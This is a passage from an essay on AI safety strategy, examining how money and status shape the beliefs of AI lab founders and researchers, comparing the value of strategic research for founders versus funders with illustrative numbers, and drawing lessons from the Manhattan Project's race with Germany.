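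A handful of those interviewed disliked the project itself, because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories about how their work would help. That is a reasonable objection to simply funding more papers. But the theory that nine experts complained about was mostly about how a superintelligence would behave, and hardly any of it covered how an investor or a rival laboratory would.

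### How incentives change beliefs

Jan Kulveit, the Prague researcher whose group kept its ideas for improving language models to itself, gave the reply to Ngo that most weakens the distinction between ignorance and incentives. He argued that money, status and power usually shift people's beliefs until the rewarding action seems harmless, or even helpful. People rarely think, "I will help to kill everyone for a pile of money." They also pass their changed beliefs on to colleagues, so a whole community can come to share the mistake.

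Kulveit wrote that intelligence "is not protective", because a clever person just produces cleverer justifications. This counts against strategic research, which gives clever people more material for those justifications. In the 2013 race model, for example, a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. A cautious reader might conclude that nobody should start another team, and an ambitious one that their own team should get as far ahead as possible.

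Ngo recalls flinching away from doubting Altman when Altman argued that faster progress would make AI safer. Altman's later plans for chip factories shocked Ngo because they contradicted that argument more completely than he had been able to imagine. He already had reasons for doubt, but the people around him and his own wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI had narrowed what he was willing to consider.

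Ignorance and incentives can also work together in an organisation. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that from 2018 the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science-fiction alarmism. Anything that caused controversy could bring a stern email. The resistance came mainly from middle managers, who did not know enough to see that AGI was plausible in the near term and whose job was to protect the company's reputation. Changing the policy took months of internal argument. Changing only what the managers knew, or only their incentives, would have left the other cause in place.

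Some people do resist the incentives. One researcher told Kulveit that he could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities, but would rather not die. Kulveit answered that he knew perhaps tens of people who could keep that in mind in a sensible way. Ngo thinks a few leaders of this kind may be enough, since others can learn from them.

It is hard to tell an honest mistake from a rationalisation. After reading Ngo's account of Christiano's choices, Sam Marks of Anthropic thought he would have made the same ones, which suggests that a thoughtful person could reach them in good faith. But Marks works for a company that benefits from such choices. Ngo proposed that the field should presume rationalisation whenever someone relies on an uncheckable claim about what would otherwise have happened, unless that person has a record of standing up to an employer. Another participant objected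 that this would rule out too many good plans, and that people have to reason about what would otherwise have happened somehow.

Ngo compared the situation to the years before the First World War, when each government had a fairly reasonable case for arming itself. Marks suggested that some safety researchers are like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo extended the comparison by imagining that the engineers' success attracts a wave of new investment in weapons. Each engineer could still point to civilians saved, but the movement to prevent the war would have become part of the arms industry.

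### Incentives that someone could have foreseen

Ignorance and incentives are also hard to separate because strategic knowledge includes knowing how people, including founders, respond to rewards. OpenAI's leaders had strong incentives to accept Microsoft's terms in 2019, but the backfire was also a failure of knowledge in 2015. The founders could have asked then what a laboratory determined to match Google would do when donations ran short, and nothing in the released emails suggests that they did.

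The timing of advice therefore matters. Before there are shares to sell or staff to lose, a founder may still be willing to sign an agreement that will hurt them later. Advice given afterwards is harder to follow because it could mean giving up what the founder has gained since.

But motivated reasoning most easily distorts predictions about oneself. A founder may accept that laboratories usually break their promises and still expect to be the exception. Funders are better placed to use this kind of research, because they can ask how similar organisations behaved without having to doubt their own character.

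Experience is an unreliable substitute for strategic research. Ngo thinks nearly all the value of his time at OpenAI came from learning first-hand how to deal with people who were working against him, and that the same was true for Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left and became a prominent public critic. But Ngo's impression is that most of the alignment researchers there became worse at this.

### A founder and a funder

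The rough formula for the value of strategic research can be applied to a founder and a funder. This version assumes the research reaches the decision-maker, and it separates accepting a finding from acting on it. It gives the share of expected harm that the research prevents.

The numbers below are illustrative and fit the cases loosely. The founder stands to gain a laboratory, and the funder is a charity that owns no shares in it.

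| | Founder: chance | Founder: total if this were certain | Funder: chance | Funder: total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research finds a better option | 0.6 | 3% | 0.6 | 34% |
| The decider accepts it | 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.8 | 25% |
| The decider acts on it | 0.2 | 9% | 0.7 | 29% |
| Nobody else takes the step | 0.3 | 6% | 0.6 | 34% |
| **All four multiplied** | **1.8%** | | **20%** | |

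The founder would probably not have acted on more strategic research, since OpenAI's leaders wrote down the danger of racing and then went on competing. The funder would have been more likely to act on it, because a funder can turn down a grant and still have a job, a fortune to give away and other projects to support.

Research of the same quality prevents a share of the harm eleven times as large when the reader is a funder rather than a founder, mostly because the funder is three and a half times as likely to act on it. When the reader is a founder, perfect research would raise the share prevented only from 1.8% to 3%, while certainty that the founder would act on the advice would raise it to 9%. When the reader is a funder, perfect research would help as much as certainty that nobody else would pay.

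The two percentages are shares of different harms, since founding a laboratory normally does more than funding one. Open Philanthropy's grant made up 22.5% of the donations OpenAI received up to 2021. If it also caused 22.5% of the harm, preventing 20% of the grant's harm amounts to preventing 4.5% of the total, still two and a half times the founder's 1.8%. If the grant caused less than about 9% of the harm, advising the founder would be worth more.

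These results are sensitive to the estimates behind them. If each of the founder's four chances were 50% larger, the total would be about 9%, and if each were a third smaller, it would be 0.4%. The replacement figure for the funder may be too high, because OpenAI could probably have found much of the money elsewhere. Halving that figure to 0.3 halves the funder's total to 10%. The calculation also leaves out research that does harm, for instance by persuading an investor that AGI is worth owning.

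### The cost of delay

Delaying a decision for research has a downside even if the research finds nothing. If the founder is right that the laboratory will make the world safer, each month of delay loses some of that benefit. In the example, waiting is worthwhile for the founder only if the loss is less than 1.8% of the harm at stake, and for the funder only if it is less than 20%.

Research done in advance avoids this delay. OpenAI launched less than seven months after Altman's first email, so a study that began with the email might well have finished too late. Three researchers working for two years beforehand, at $150,000 a year each, would have cost $900,000 and delayed nobody.

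Advice that succeeds can also do harm, because it may delay AI's benefits. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, and almost 1% of people die each year, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about two percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now.

Delay can also be a benefit, but the simple calculation leaves this out by counting a late substitute as a full replacement. If a two-year delay prevents a quarter of the harm, the founder's last factor rises from 0.3 to 0.475, and the total from 1.8% to nearly 3%.

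### When the bomb's builders learned they were alone

The atomic bomb project is a rare test of what happens when the stated reason for a race disappears. Leo Szilard and his colleagues had pressed for an American bomb because they feared a German one. But Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 (Belfield 2022, *Are you really in a race?*).

That same month Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German effort. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also served his goal of speeding up the American programme.

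The evidence against a German bomb then built up slowly:

- **1943:** British intelligence concluded that the German work was going nowhere. Federation of American Scientists (1994) puts this as early as the summer, and adds that the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. Wellerstein puts it by the end of the year.
- **January 1944:** General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but refused to treat this as final while any definite possibility remained.
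- **June 1944:** Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that there *had been* a serious race with Germany. In February he had told some of them that the country was probably in one.
- **November 1944:** Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of a mission to inspect captured German sites, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time.

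Groves did not fully rule out a German bomb until the spring of 1945. Wellerstein observes that this remaining doubt was convenient for Groves, because the prospect of a German bomb was terrible enough to justify nearly anything. A laboratory that fears a secret rival can reason the same way, since nobody can prove that the rival does not exist.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He later said that the end of the German threat removed his whole purpose in being there. He may have had other reasons too. Belfield, following the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, writes that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from telling colleagues why he was going. His colleagues had much the same information, but according to CERN Courier few of them questioned whether to carry on.

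Hardly any of the Manhattan Project scientists were getting rich, so people can be kept in a project without large financial rewards. They had colleagues they admired and a problem they had nearly solved. Some could also continue without deceiving themselves, because the war with Japan was still going on. Wellerstein stresses that the project's purpose gradually changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. A scientist who believed the bomb would end that war sooner could accept the evidence about Germany and keep working.

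The news would have been far more useful in 1942, when the Americans were about to move from research to production. Belfield estimates that the scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because a country at peace would have struggled to justify the cost. Learning the truth about Germany before the factories were built might have prevented some of that acceleration. By the end of 1944 most of the work was done, and Belfield agreed with a reader that stopping such a project is probably harder than not starting it.

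Ellsberg had a similar experience at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In his first summer he worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, and did not join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961 he learned that the Soviet lead in missiles did not exist and changed his mind, but the American build-up continued.

Readers of the essay objected that Belfield had chosen cases in which people overestimated a rival. People also underestimate rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale, not a claim about which mistake is more common, and he thought the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The most useful part of the story for strategic research is that after the information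 arrived, a general doubted it and nearly all the scientists stayed.

### Advising people and changing the rules

Most strategic research before 2015 was advice, which works only if the people who stand to gain from ignoring it follow it anyway. Research on rules and institutions is meant to change what those people stand to gain. It could produce a grant agreement that stops payments if a charity becomes a company, a way for inspectors to verify a slowdown, or a law that makes developers pay for the damage they cause.

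A rule that binds every competitor also addresses the replacement argument. If no laboratory may take a step without a safety case, a founder who holds back does not simply make room for a rival. Suppose research has a 40% chance of finding a workable rule, governments have a 20% chance of adopting it, and the rule has a 50% chance of surviving lobbying and evasion. If it then prevents 90% of the harm it covers, the expected reduction in that harm is 3.6%. That is only twice the founder's figure, but it applies to the harm from every laboratory the rule covers.

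The chance of adoption is the low number in that example because legislators have their own incentives. Three of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had given up on policy and the public too early. Others saw ways rules could fail. David Krueger compared a law without public support to a speed limit, which most drivers break a little. Ben Cottier warned that regulation might slow careful countries and let a reckless one get ahead.

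A rule also needs a way to check that people keep it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, assumed that the United States would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had closed its own programme, but the treaty had no inspectors who could have shown Moscow this.

Smaller institutional changes would not need legislation. Ngo, for example, wants people in the field to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false. He thinks that if Amodei had announced that he intended not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's staff and supporters could have responded when the company changed course. Unlike private advice, a public statement makes it harder to change one's mind quietly.

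Kulveit points out that people get almost no credit for steps they do not take. One participant suggested that researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of a dangerous idea and reveal the idea once somebody else had used it, to prove that they had held back. Another replied that showing the idea was good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. It may be easier to reward people for their general restraint than for each idea they withhold. Oliver Habryka says he is much more likely to invite an independent theorist to his private events than a former employee of an AI company, so restraint already earns some status in his circle. A funder could do more by offering secure salaries to people who turn down jobs at AI labs.

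Strategy researchers have incentives too. One participant asked who would get the money if Anthropic gave away $5 billion in a year, and expected it to go to people who already had status or who courted the donors. A researcher hoping for such a grant has a reason not to conclude that founding Anthropic was a mistake. Researchers are therefore more likely to reach unwelcome conclusions about AI companies if their funders do not own shares in those companies.
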